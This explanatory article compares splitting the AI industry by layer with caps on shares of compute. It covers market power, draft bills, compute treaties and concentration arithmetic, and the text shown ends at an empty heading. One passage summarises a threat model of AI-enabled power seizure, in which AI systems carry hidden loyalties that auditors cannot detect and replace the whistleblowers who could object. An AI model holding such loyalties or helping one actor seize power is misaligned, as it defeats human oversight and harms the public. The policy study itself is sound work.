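# Splitting the AI Industry by Layer or Capping Shares of Compute: Two Tools Against Concentrated AI Power

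## What are layer separation and compute caps, and what are they meant to prevent?

Layer separation and compute caps are two kinds of rule that would limit how much power any one company, government or person could gain through artificial intelligence (AI). Layer separation, which lawyers also call vertical or structural separation, bars a firm from owning or operating businesses in two or more specified layers of the AI industry, such as data centres and AI models. It does not limit how large each business can grow. A compute cap limits how much computing power any one actor may hold or use, whatever mix of businesses the actor runs. The cap can be an absolute amount or a share of some total.

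Separation is an old tool of competition policy, and the people who want to apply it to AI mostly worry about high prices and rivals being shut out. Compute caps come largely from work on AI safety and security, where one fear is that an actor could get so far ahead in AI that nobody could restrain it.

### The stack, from chip to chatbot

Policy writers commonly picture the AI industry as a stack of four layers (chips, cloud computing, models and applications), each dependent on the ones below. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) illustrates the stack with OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT.

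AI systems such as ChatGPT need specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them and leaves the manufacturing to companies such as TSMC of Taiwan. *Testimony of Asad Ramzanali* (Ramzanali, 2026), given to a subcommittee of the US Congress, puts Nvidia's share of all AI chip revenue at more than 90%. Cloud companies install the chips in data centres, supply power and cooling, and rent out their use. OpenAI trained its models largely on Nvidia chips in Microsoft's data centres. Amazon (28%), Microsoft (21%) and Google (14%) together hold almost two thirds of the cloud market, which includes ordinary computing as well as AI.

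The third layer is the model, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which encode patterns from the training data and determine its output. The application is the part the user sees. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the application passes it to a model, chips in a data centre compute the answer, and the application displays it.

OpenAI makes both the model and the application here, but it and its competitors also sell outside developers access to their models. Windsurf, a coding assistant, ran by default on a version of Claude, the model made by OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

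Some companies reach much further down the stack. Google designs its own AI chips, runs one of the three largest clouds, owns the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine, according to Ramzanali's 2026 essay *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Amazon and Microsoft also operate at all four layers. Ramzanali's talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* compared the layers to coal, rail, plants and manufacturing. The analogy illustrates the worry behind separation, since a railway that also owns factories has a reason to deliver a competitor's coal late.

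### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. Besides skilled people, AI development needs data, algorithms and compute, and of these only compute is physical. Sastry, Heim and colleagues give four reasons why this makes it attractive to regulators in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large clusters of chips draw so much electricity that outsiders can detect them. An owner or a government can withhold a chip, whereas anyone who obtains an algorithm can copy it. Inspectors can measure computing power in fairly objective units. A handful of companies dominate the key steps of production, so regulators have few places to watch.

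There are two basic units, and they measure different things. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication, on numbers in a format that allows fractions. Developers state the size of a training run as the total number of FLOP it took. The other unit counts hardware. AI chips differ a great deal in speed, so the research group Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) gives the rule:

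H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 chip performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The conversion uses the peak speed in each chip's specifications, at 8-bit precision where the chip supports it. Actual performance depends on the task, so two fleets with the same number of H100-equivalents may not be equally useful.

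Chips provide computing capacity, while FLOP measure how much computation is done. A company that runs 100,000 H100s for two months performs as many operations as one that runs 200,000 for one month, if both keep their chips equally busy. A rule based on chip counts would distinguish between these two companies, but a rule based on FLOP per training run would not.

Developers use compute mainly for training and inference. Training produces a model by processing enormous quantities of data and adjusting the model's weights. Inference is running the finished model, for example to answer a question. One training run takes far more compute than one answer, but popular systems give so many answers that, as Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024, inference took the majority of all AI compute. At OpenAI, compute in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and research and training combined,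 according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than big training runs. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. One million could support dozens of simultaneous training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023.

### Market power and the decisive lead

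Market power is the ability of a firm to raise prices, worsen its terms or exclude rivals without losing much business. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that parts of the AI stack are already monopolies or oligopolies, and that this can distort markets, slow innovation and concentrate private power. Ramzanali and Rajan list the practices to expect from a firm with market power: favouring its own products over those of customers who compete with it, refusing or slowing service to a customer, and making customers buy one product to get another.

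Their main example is Windsurf. In May 2025 the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would cut off the company's direct access to Claude models. An Anthropic co-founder said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. That is a reasonable commercial motive, but Anthropic was also selling a programming assistant of its own. Lower in the stack, the US Federal Trade Commission found that a large cloud company had put a start-up behind a partnered model developer in the queue for its best chips.

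Anthropic's own suppliers could treat it the same way. In its prospectus for investors, summarised in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), Anthropic names Amazon, Google and Microsoft as its three main cloud suppliers. All three are also its competitors, investors and customers. Anthropic warns that these suppliers could serve their own compute needs first, and could learn things about its business that would help them compete with it.

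Separation goes after this conflict of interest. A cloud company with no models of its own has much less reason to starve a model developer of chips. Ramzanali accordingly asked Congress to consider prohibiting companies that supply chips or computing infrastructure from operating the AI businesses that depend on them. (The "ownership caps" in the same testimony are limits on the shares that a supplier may hold in its customers, and have nothing to do with compute.)

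A different kind of harm is a decisive lead, an advantage in AI capability so large that rivals, courts and governments could no longer check whoever holds it. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes one way to gain such a lead, which it calls "exclusive access". It concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking. Many actors with such systems could keep each other in check, so the danger arises if only a few people have them. The paper predicts that access will narrow in two ways.

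Power over AI could become concentrated in fewer projects. The rising cost of developing the strongest models squeezes out smaller developers, and a government might merge the remaining ones into a single national project. Once AI can do AI research, the first developer to automate its research might also pull away from the others very quickly. A head start of a few months, about as long as companies already use new models internally before releasing them, could then amount to an enormous gap. The leader could extend its lead by buying more chips, sabotaging competitors or lobbying for restrictions on them.

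Access could also narrow within a project. Companies will probably withhold the most dangerous capabilities from the public and perhaps from most of their staff, while a chief executive or head of state could demand unrestricted use. Today many researchers need to work with the newest models. If AI replaces those researchers, only a handful of senior people might still have access.

At that point the usual checks start to fail. Auditors with weaker AI may be unable to tell whether the leader's systems have a hidden loyalty to one person. Outsiders may not know how strong those systems are, since in April 2025 no law required companies to disclose the capabilities of models they used only internally. An AI workforce could develop weapons with no human employees to blow the whistle, or hack autonomous weapons an army had already deployed.

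These arguments concern systems that did not exist when Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote, and much of the reasoning depends on the claim that a small lead will grow. The model market so far suggests that leads can be short. At the end of 2023, OpenAI received half of what businesses spent on access to models. By 2025 its share was 27%, and Anthropic's was 40%. But shares of sales are weak evidence of what happens once AI speeds up its own development. Ramzanali and Rajan, who write from a competition policy perspective, raise the same doubt. They write that the lead may stop passing from one company to another if models become better than people at improving models.

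Either harm can occur without the other. A cloud monopolist with a mediocre model could overcharge the whole economy and still have to obey a court order. A laboratory with modest sales could have a far stronger model in-house than anything on the market, and competition authorities could miss it because they usually look at prices and market share. The two harms are still connected, because a company can use profits from market power to buy chips.

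A cap on each actor's share of compute is meant to keep several actors close enough in capability to check one another. It therefore addresses the concentration of power between projects but does little about concentration within them, because a chief executive whose company stays under the cap can still shut out everyone else in the company. Forethought favours audits for hidden loyalties, more government oversight and shared access to the strongest systems for several independent parties, and its main recommendations include neither caps nor separation.

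### Three imaginary firms

To see how the two tools differ, suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute, all in use.

| Firm | What it does | Units it owns | Units it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Designs chips, runs a cloud, builds models | 40 | 20 |
| B | Runs a large cloud and nothing else | 35 | 0 |
| C | Builds the best model, on chips that it rents from A and B | 0 | 45 |
| All others | Various | 25 | 35 |

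A rule that separates chips and cloud from models would break up Firm A. It would leave B alone, and also C, although C has the best model and uses the most compute. (A rule that separated models from applications could reach C, if C also sold a chatbot.)

A cap's effect depends on its level and on whether it counts compute owned or compute used. Under a 30% cap on compute owned, A and B would be over the limit and would have to sell 15 units between them, but C could rent those same units from the new owners and carry on as before. Under a 30% cap on compute used, only C would be over the limit, and it would have to give up a third of the compute it uses. If the ownership cap were 38%, only A would be over it.

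The real industry looks much like this. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google resembles Firm A. It owned about a quarter of the total, and its laboratory Google DeepMind probably used less than half of that, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the compute in operation but owned hardly any. Oracle's AI chip business, which mainly rents chips out, is closer to Firm B. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes the compute a laboratory rents to the cloud company, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in a ranking by ownership.

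Anthropic is the closest match for Firm C, but it may not remain so. Around the end of September 2026, it began signing leases for what it calls Anthropic Direct, a plan to depend less on its competitors' clouds. Forlini reports that partners will find the sites and power and manage the data centres, while Anthropic pays about $125 billion in rent over five years. Lawmakers would have to decide whether such a lease counts as ownership under a cap, and whether it puts Anthropic in the cloud business under a separation rule.

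## How would splitting the AI industry by layer work?

Proposals to split the AI industry disagree about which layers to separate, and some would leave ownership alone and instead regulate how a company treats its customers. All of them start from the problem of a supplier that competes with its own customers.

### Why an integrated supplier favours itself

A cloud company that builds an AI model may also rent chips to an independent developer with a competing model. The cloud company can charge the developer more than it charges its own model team, and when chips are scarce, it can fill the developer's order last. It can also watch how the developer uses the cloud and copy the products that sell.

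There is some evidence of each. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reported that large cloud companies gave better prices to business partners, especially model developers in which they had invested (Ramzanali 2025, *How to Regulate the Cloud*). The example of the start-up that lost its place in the queue for chips comes from the same investigation. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* cites several companies that accused Amazon's cloud, Amazon Web Services (AWS), of building its own versions of their products. Fear of copying alone can do damage. Venture capitalists speak of a "kill zone" around dominant platforms, where they decline to fund start-ups.

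Whether favouritism pays depends on what the cloud company owns. Suppose it makes the developer wait for chips, and loses $5 million in rental profit as a result. Some of the developer's customers give up and switch to the cloud company's own model, which earns $12 million from them. The delay has paid off by $7 million. (These figures are invented.) If the cloud company owns only a fraction *s* of the model business, the delay pays when

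*s* × profit from customers who switch > rental profit lost

Here that means any stake above 5/12, or about 42%. Separation sets *s* to zero. A cloud company with no stake loses $5 million by delivering late and gains nothing, so it wants to deliver on time.

After a split, nobody has to prove that a particular delay was deliberate, which outsiders can rarely do. When Anthropic cut off Windsurf, a spokesperson quoted by Ramzanali and Rajan said the company was prioritising capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Only Anthropic knows how much that reason mattered compared with its wish to protect its own coding assistant.

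Some economists doubt that even an owner has much motive to cripple a good customer. They argue that a cloud monopolist can already take all the available profit through the prices it charges, so it would gain nothing by doing so. Narechania and Sitaraman reply that the theory has exceptions. A gatekeeper can hold up new applications to extract extra revenue, which discourages future ones. The theory also fits poorly when a customer, such as a successful model developer, could become a rival.

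### Where each proposal would cut

Narechania and Sitaraman would separate the cloud from the models and applications above it. Cloud companies would sell computing much as utilities sell electricity. Chips and cloud could stay together if regulators decided the combination improved the service.

Their article also recommends non-discrimination duties, which let a company own both businesses but require it to offer outside customers the same access and prices as its own units. The article describes these duties as possibly "second-best" against self-preferencing, because regulators have to monitor conduct instead of checking who owns what. But it treats them as useful even after a split, since an independent cloud company could still turn customers away or charge some of them prohibitive prices.

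Ramzanali turned the idea into a draft bill. It covers any company that offers infrastructure services (rented servers, storage and networks) or platform services (tools for running one's own programs on them), as well as anyone who owns such a company. Twelve months after the bill became law, a covered company could no longer own, control or have a "beneficial interest" in a business that does any of the following:

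- develops, sells or uses AI models
- develops, sells or uses AI applications
- sells finished software over the internet, such as web-based email

Holding at least 25% of a company's shares, profits or board seats counts as control. A smaller holding still counts as a beneficial interest if it brings access to competitively sensitive information or influence over strategy. The separated companies could not share directors, employees or contractors.

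The wording covers even businesses that merely use AI, so Amazon could hardly comply by selling its Nova models and keeping AWS, because its online shop uses AI too. The only exception is for AI that a cloud company uses solely to improve its own operations. In practice, Amazon, Microsoft and Google would have to sell their clouds, which is what Ramzanali asks for in *Issues in Science and Technology*. Read literally, the text would also stop an independent AWS from running Bedrock, its service for offering customers AI models, including those of other companies.

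Ramzanali adds non-discrimination duties in a separate section of the bill. A cloud company could not favour affiliates when chips are short, give volume discounts or free credits, charge customers for moving their data out, or use what it learns from customers' private activity to plan other products.

The bill has one large exemption, for companies that run computing infrastructure only for their own use. Anthropic could therefore lease whole data centres without counting as a cloud company, as long as it kept the capacity for itself. Meta's data centres would be exempt too, and Ramzanali acknowledges that the exemption leaves some vertical integration in place. It might also help Google, which could try to sell the part of its cloud that serves outside customers and keep the data centres it uses to train and run its own models.

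The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* lists several ways to split the industry without choosing among them. Lawmakers could bar cloud companies from the market for foundation models (large, general-purpose AI models), or make the big technology companies sell their cloud businesses. They could keep model developers out of other AI markets. They could also bar chip designers from investing in AI developers, which would affect Nvidia, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic. The toolkit also includes rules against self-preferencing (companies favoring their own products), so it covers both approaches.

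*AI Neutrality*, the 2026 proposal by Ramzanali and Rajan, would regulate the boundary between models and applications without making any company sell off part of its business. It would forbid model developers to discriminate unreasonably among similar customers in access, price, speed or quality, so Anthropic could not have cut off Windsurf. A developer could still charge more for faster service if the offer was open to all, and could refuse criminals or customers who posed a security risk.

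The duty would also cover favours to companies in which a developer has a financial interest. OpenAI's start-up fund, for example, invested in Harvey, a legal software company that uses OpenAI's models, which gives OpenAI a reason to treat Harvey better than its competitors. But the duty would apply only to models that a developer sells access to, so a laboratory that kept its strongest model in-house would not have to share it with outsiders. People who fear a decisive lead worry most about this situation.

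### Who would have to sell what

The table applies each cut separately to six companies. It uses the holdings that Ramzanali and Rajan described between September 2025 and early 2026, together with Anthropic's 2026 prospectus, which still lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft as investors. "Or" marks a choice between two things to sell.

| Company | Chips from cloud | Cloud from models | Models from applications |
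|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Its chip design business, or Google Cloud | Google Cloud, or the Gemini models and its stake in Anthropic | Gemini, or Search, Maps, Drive and other products that use AI |
| Microsoft | Its chip design business, or its cloud, Azure | Azure, or its own models and its stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic | Its models and stakes, or Office, Outlook and GitHub |
| Amazon | Its chip design business, or AWS | AWS, or the Nova models and its stake in Anthropic | Nova and the Anthropic stake, or its online shop and smart-home devices |
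| Meta | Nothing, if data centres for its own use are exempt | Nothing, on the same condition | Its models, or WhatsApp, Instagram and Messenger |
| OpenAI | Possibly its interest in the chip designer AMD | Possibly its interests in the cloud company CoreWeave and the data-centre venture Stargate | The GPT models, or ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex |
| Anthropic | Nothing | Nothing, unless leased data centres count as a cloud | The Claude models, or its chatbot and its coding agent, Claude Code |

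The burden of separating cloud from models would fall almost entirely on Google, Microsoft and Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two largest sellers of access to models in 2025, would keep their main businesses and would probably gain, because their suppliers would no longer compete with them.

The size of each stake matters under a rule like Ramzanali's. By mid-2025, Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI for a claim to 49% of its future profits up to a limit, well over the 25% threshold. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had about 14% of Anthropic, which would count only if it came with inside information or influence. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic. These positions have since changed, partly because Microsoft and Nvidia announced in November 2025 that they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic.

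A company that sold its cloud could keep its stakes in AI developers, because the draft bill restricts owners of clouds. If Amazon sold AWS, for example, it could keep its shares in Anthropic and buy more, but it could not also keep a quarter of AWS.

Separating chip businesses from cloud businesses is riskier. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all design chips partly so they can buy fewer from Nvidia. If their chip businesses became independent and sold to every cloud company, Nvidia would face several new competitors, the outcome that Narechania and Sitaraman consider best for competition. But if those businesses failed without a guaranteed customer, Nvidia would be stronger than before. None of the proposals requires this separation.

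Separating models from applications would affect all six companies. OpenAI, for example, would have to choose between keeping its models and keeping ChatGPT. Only the AI Now Institute's list includes anything close to this separation. Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a non-discrimination duty at this boundary.

### What a split leaves alone

None of these splits limits how big a company can be within one layer. AWS would still have 28% of the cloud market the day after its sale. Nvidia could leave the cloud business, sell its shares in AI developers and still collect more than 90% of all AI chip revenue. OpenAI could double its computing power every year without breaking a rule that separates clouds from models, as long as it rented the chips.

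A split does not end favouritism either. TSMC manufactures chips for other companies and sells no phones or computers of its own, yet during shortages it gave Apple's orders priority over chips for networking equipment and PCs. Apple also reportedly secured all of TSMC's capacity for what was then its most advanced type of chip. A supplier can prefer a customer because it is large and pays early, and an independent AWS might treat a leading AI developer in the same way. (Long-term contracts could also recreate much of the old relationship.)

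Separation could still slow some companies down by cutting off a major source of funding. AWS brings in 66% of Amazon's profits, according to *Issues in Science and Technology*. Without that money, Amazon would have to pay for its AI models from retail and advertising, or raise money from outside investors. OpenAI and Anthropic already depend on outside money, so separation would affect their funding much less.

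### The case against splitting

The technology industry's main objection is that competition is already strong. *Intense Competition Across the AI Stack* (2025), from the American technology trade association CCIA, counts more than 250 foundation models developed by at least 94 companies since 2018. More than half of these models have open licences, so a start-up can build on one instead of training its own. Investors put roughly $8 billion into AI chip start-ups in 2021 and again in 2022. Cloud companies compete for AI developers with special offers and dedicated services. CCIA warns that a blanket ban on vertical integration could halt the exchange between layers that drives progress, and recommends dealing with specific abuses as they arise.

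A count of models is a poor guide to who has the customers. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together took 88% of what businesses spent on access to models, according to figures that Ramzanali and Rajan cite. Open models give customers an alternative, but Narechania and Sitaraman point out that these models still need chips and clouds, layers that a few large companies also dominate. CCIA treats the special offers as a sign of competition, but Ramzanali argues that free credits reach start-ups just when they are making long-term technical choices and then tie them to one provider.

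CCIA argues that the rapid turnover among leading models shows that no company's lead is secure. Ramzanali and Rajan suggest that it may instead produce a "serial monopoly", in which each leader exploits its position for the few months it lasts. That is possible, but customers who can expect a better model within months have some protection that customers of an ordinary monopoly lack. The evidence of market power is stronger for cloud companies. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, found that the large ones earned profits significantly above the level it would expect in a competitive market, even though the cost of computing had fallen.

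The harder objection is that a company that designs the chip, the data centre and the model together can make them more efficient by fitting each to the others. Inference benefits in particular, because a chip made for one repetitive task can do it more cheaply than a general-purpose one. Narechania and Sitaraman accept that such gains may be substantial, and are unsure whether integration or competition serves application developers better. They add that a company's technical arguments for integration are hard to separate from its financial interest in it. They propose a regulator with the expertise and legal power to examine these arguments.

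Ramzanali answers that some investors believe the stock market undervalues conglomerates and that a separate AWS or Azure could be worth more to shareholders. An independent cloud might also attract customers who now hesitate to buy from a competitor. These gains would reduce any loss to shareholders, but they do not show that separate companies could build AI as cheaply as integrated ones.

The advocates make a stronger case when they argue that integration has drawbacks too. If start-ups avoid markets that a cloud company might enter, the public loses the products they would have built. Narechania and Sitaraman give the internet as a precedent. American rules kept the companies that carried data at arm's length from those that offered services over the network, and the services flourished. But that network was already mature, while chips and models are still changing quickly, so the gains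 from designing them together may be larger.

### Steps in Congress

The most direct attempt to put separation into law is the National AI Charter Act, which Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Seattle, released on October 1, 2026. It is a framework for legislation, not yet a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), every AI company would need a federal charter, and a company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems, but not both. The framework would also ban overlapping boards, cross-shareholdings and exclusive bundling deals.

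Jayapal, whose district includes Amazon's headquarters, was asked on December 1 whether AWS would have to divest either its cloud infrastructure or its AI systems. She said it would, according to Saxena (2026) in *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems*.

The framework would also bar chartered AI companies from operating search engines or social media, and from owning retailers, banks or drug companies. Google might therefore have to choose between Gemini and its search engine even after selling its cloud business. Meta, which Ramzanali's draft would barely affect, might have to give up either its models or its social networks. But Broadband Breakfast notes that the framework does not define "AI company" or explain how its limits would apply to different kinds of corporate group. Without those details, it is unclear which companies would have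 to sell which businesses.

Congress has considered structural separation for technology companies before. In 2021 Jayapal introduced the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which would have stopped dominant online platforms from owning businesses that create conflicts of interest. It had bipartisan support and the House Judiciary Committee approved it, but Congress never passed it. Ramzanali modelled parts of the cloud bill on the act's text.

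A milder measure has more senior sponsors. In June 2026 Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar reintroduced the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill on competition among online platforms, again over industry opposition (Roll Call, *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition*, 2026). The R Street Institute's *Mornings with Brian Haldane* (2026) discusses the bill's possible effects on AI. An earlier version would have banned self-preferencing by large platforms without breaking them up. Ramzanali and Rajan think that version would probably have covered AI models, but only after the FTC and the Justice Department had designated a company's service as a covered platform.

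## How does a fixed computing limit differ from a cap on share?

A law that forced Amazon to sell its cloud business would leave both companies free to buy as many chips as they could afford. Limits on compute restrict size directly, but people use "compute cap" for rules that have little in common.

The proposals come in four kinds. A reporting threshold gives developers extra duties, such as safety tests, if they use more than a set amount of compute, but still allows them to exceed it. A fixed ceiling forbids exceeding a set amount. A share cap limits each actor to a fraction of everyone's compute. A division rule governs how a company splits its own compute, however much it has, for example by setting how much it must reserve for customers.

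Only a share cap limits an actor's computing power relative to everyone else's. A company that owned nearly every AI chip in the world could comply with the other three kinds of rule, at least as their supporters have drafted them so far.

### Reporting thresholds

Lawmakers have mostly chosen reporting thresholds. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. In June 2026, Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety tests for certain models above 10²⁵ FLOP (Quartz, 2026). Under Anthropic's plan, the government could block or delay the release of a dangerous model, but training a model above the threshold would remain legal.

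Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* that the thresholds are there because more capable models could do extreme harm and are likely to have dangerous abilities nobody has yet observed. Training compute is a rough guide to capability, and a developer can estimate it before a run begins. But a company that can pay for the tests may train as many models as it likes.

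### Fixed ceilings

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) drafts a treaty that would ban any AI system that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop, whether it belonged to a company or an army. Developers of systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits. According to *Close the Gates* (Aguirre, 2024), OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which is 20 times the treaty's ceiling. The treaty covers possession and use as well as development, so it would have outlawed GPT-4 even though the model was already on sale.

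*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a more detailed 2025 draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, has the same 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling but lets people keep using existing models. A coalition led by the United States and China would approve and monitor every training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would also have to keep it in a monitored facility.

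The number 16 follows from the limits on training. Notes to a closely related draft treaty, published online with the book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, assume that the chips run at half their peak speed, which for an H100 is about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision. The time needed for 10²² FLOP is then

10²² ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 100 times as long, about two years. Someone with 16 hidden chips could therefore do small experiments, but a banned run would be impractical. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. According to the notes, the limit might have to come down to eight chips, although a limit that low would be harder for inspectors to enforce.

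*How to not build AGI* (2025), a chapter of the physicist Anthony Aguirre's book-length essay *Keep the Future Human*, proposes a much higher limit of 10²⁷ FLOP on the total computation behind any model's output. No AI system had used that much when Aguirre wrote it. The chapter also proposes a speed limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a system. Aguirre's earlier paper estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations per second to process text as fast as people do, so the limit would still allow at least 10,000 times human speed. Developers would have to report anything above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

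All three proposals are safety measures, meant to stop everyone, including careful and well-meaning developers, from building AI that people could not control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which calls its ceiling a "Compute Pause Button", has the same purpose. Most proposals for compute caps also aim at safety, and spreading power among several actors is at best a side effect.

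The fixed ceilings apply to a training run, a running system or a site, and none of them limits how many runs a company may carry out or how many monitored chips it may own. Under the treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, large data centres could stay in private hands, and nothing in the notes would prevent one owner from holding them all. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some new openings for authoritarian rule, but they think it creates fewer than the present course does.

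A ceiling can still narrow a lead. If every major developer has reached it, none can pull ahead by training a bigger model, though one could get ahead through better algorithms or by running more copies of its models.

Aguirre treats concentration of power as a separate problem. Keep the Future Human's *Engineering the future* presents the ban on superintelligence as the first step, because superintelligent systems would concentrate power in themselves or in whoever controlled them. It then proposes AI developed by governments and non-profits, payments to the people whose data trained the models, public funds that own shares in AI companies, and AI assistants with a legal duty to put their users first. The list does not include a cap on shares of compute.

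### Dividing a company's own compute

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and policy proposals about advanced AI, would regulate what companies do with their chips. Its *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) suggests requiring leading AI companies to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish. That leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The group is confident that strict limits would be worthwhile by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, and would try out milder ones now. A 100% minimum for customers would amount to a pause in development.

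Publication is meant to help with enforcement, because a regulator can rarely tell safety research from work that makes models more capable. Most projects involve some of each. A company that used its safety compute for capability research would have to give the results to its competitors, so it would have little reason to do so. The safety minimum would begin at about 5% of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies misused all of it, and would rise once the publication rules were working. Even then, the group assumes that the safety research would advance capabilities as much as another 5% of compute would.

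The minimum for customers also has a loophole. A company could rent its models to a friendly customer, who would use them to produce training data and send it back. The proposal would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data and from training on their customers' data, and give auditors about as much access as employees have.

These percentages refer to a company's own compute, so they don't narrow the gap between companies. Suppose one developer has 2 million H100-equivalents and another has 400,000. If each could use 5% for capability research, they would have 100,000 and 20,000, and the larger developer would still have five times as much. It could also add a research chip at any time by buying 20 more chips, and revenue from the chips reserved for customers would help pay for them.

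The AI Futures Project's stated aim is to reduce existential risk, but it also sees one political advantage in simple percentages. A government could not easily use them to punish a company it disliked, whereas detailed judgements about each company's risk would be easier to abuse.

### Close relatives of a share cap

None of these proposals sets a maximum share of the world's compute for any one company or country, though a few others come closer. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) surveys ways to share the gains from AI, including *AI 2040*, a plan by the AI Futures Project that would cap total compute and make the permits tradable. A cap on the total does not limit anyone's share, so the richest companies could buy most of the permits unless another rule limits how many each may hold.

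*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) would give each large company a yearly allowance of electricity for running AI models, which it could use, save or sell. The paper warns that a handful of companies could gain "unmitigated power over the rest of society", so a limit on each company's share might seem a natural remedy. But its formula makes the allowance grow with the company:

allowance = output × efficiency benchmark × adjustment factor

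Output is the number of FLOP the company uses, and the benchmark is the amount of power allowed per FLOP. A company that doubles its output doubles its allowance. The paper rejects equal allowances as unfair to companies with hundreds of millions of users, and it excludes training because capping it would harm research. Regulators running such schemes can restrain dominant companies by setting the adjustment factor below 1 to penalise monopolistic conduct. The paper doesn't specify a market share at which they should do this.

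Some researchers have considered limits on one country's lead over others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses chips with built-in controls that could enforce agreements between governments. One possible agreement would let countries that had fallen behind veto further access to compute. The paper does not expect them to use the veto often, but the threat might persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology. A US export rule of January 2025 put percentages of compute into law, including a requirement that hyperscalers keep at least half of their compute in the United States. The rule is no longer in force, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank.

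### The arithmetic of a share cap

None of these proposals includes a figure to test, so this section uses a cap of 20% as an example. The cap is written as a fraction, *s*, which here is 0.2. Three results hold for any total amount of compute, as long as everyone obeys the cap.

If no holder can have more than a share *s* of the compute, there must be at least 1/*s* holders. With a cap of 20%, for example, four holders can account for only 80% of the compute, so there must be at least five.

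The cap also limits the Herfindahl index, a measure of market concentration equal to the sum of the squares of all the shares. No share is larger than *s*, so the square of each share is at most *s* times that share. Since the shares add up to 1, the index is at most *s*. Competition authorities usually state shares in percent, so the index runs up to 10,000, and a cap of 20% keeps it at or below 2,000.

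Finally, under a cap of *s*, one holder can have at most *s*/(1 − *s*) times as much compute as all the others combined, because the others together hold at least 1 − *s* of the total. At a 20% cap, that is 0.2/0.8, or a quarter.

| Cap on each holder | Fewest possible holders | Highest possible Herfindahl index | Largest holder compared with all others combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5,000 | Equal |
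| 25% | 4 | 2,500 | One third |
| 20% | 5 | 2,000 | One quarter |
| 10% | 10 | 1,000 | One ninth |

A 20% cap would still allow a highly concentrated market by the standard of the 2023 US merger guidelines. They set the threshold at 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and five holders with 20% each would score 2,000.

The index can also be low when one company is far ahead of every rival. Suppose one company has 20% of the world's compute and 80 others have 1% each. The index is only 480, which would normally indicate a very competitive market, yet the leader has 20 times as much compute as any rival. A share cap limits a company relative to all the others combined, but the others can counterbalance it only if they can pool their compute or if some of them are large. The cap doesn't protect against alliances either. Three companies at 20% each would together have one and a half times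 as much compute as everybody else combined, so the law would have to define when partners count as a single holder.

### What growth does to each limit

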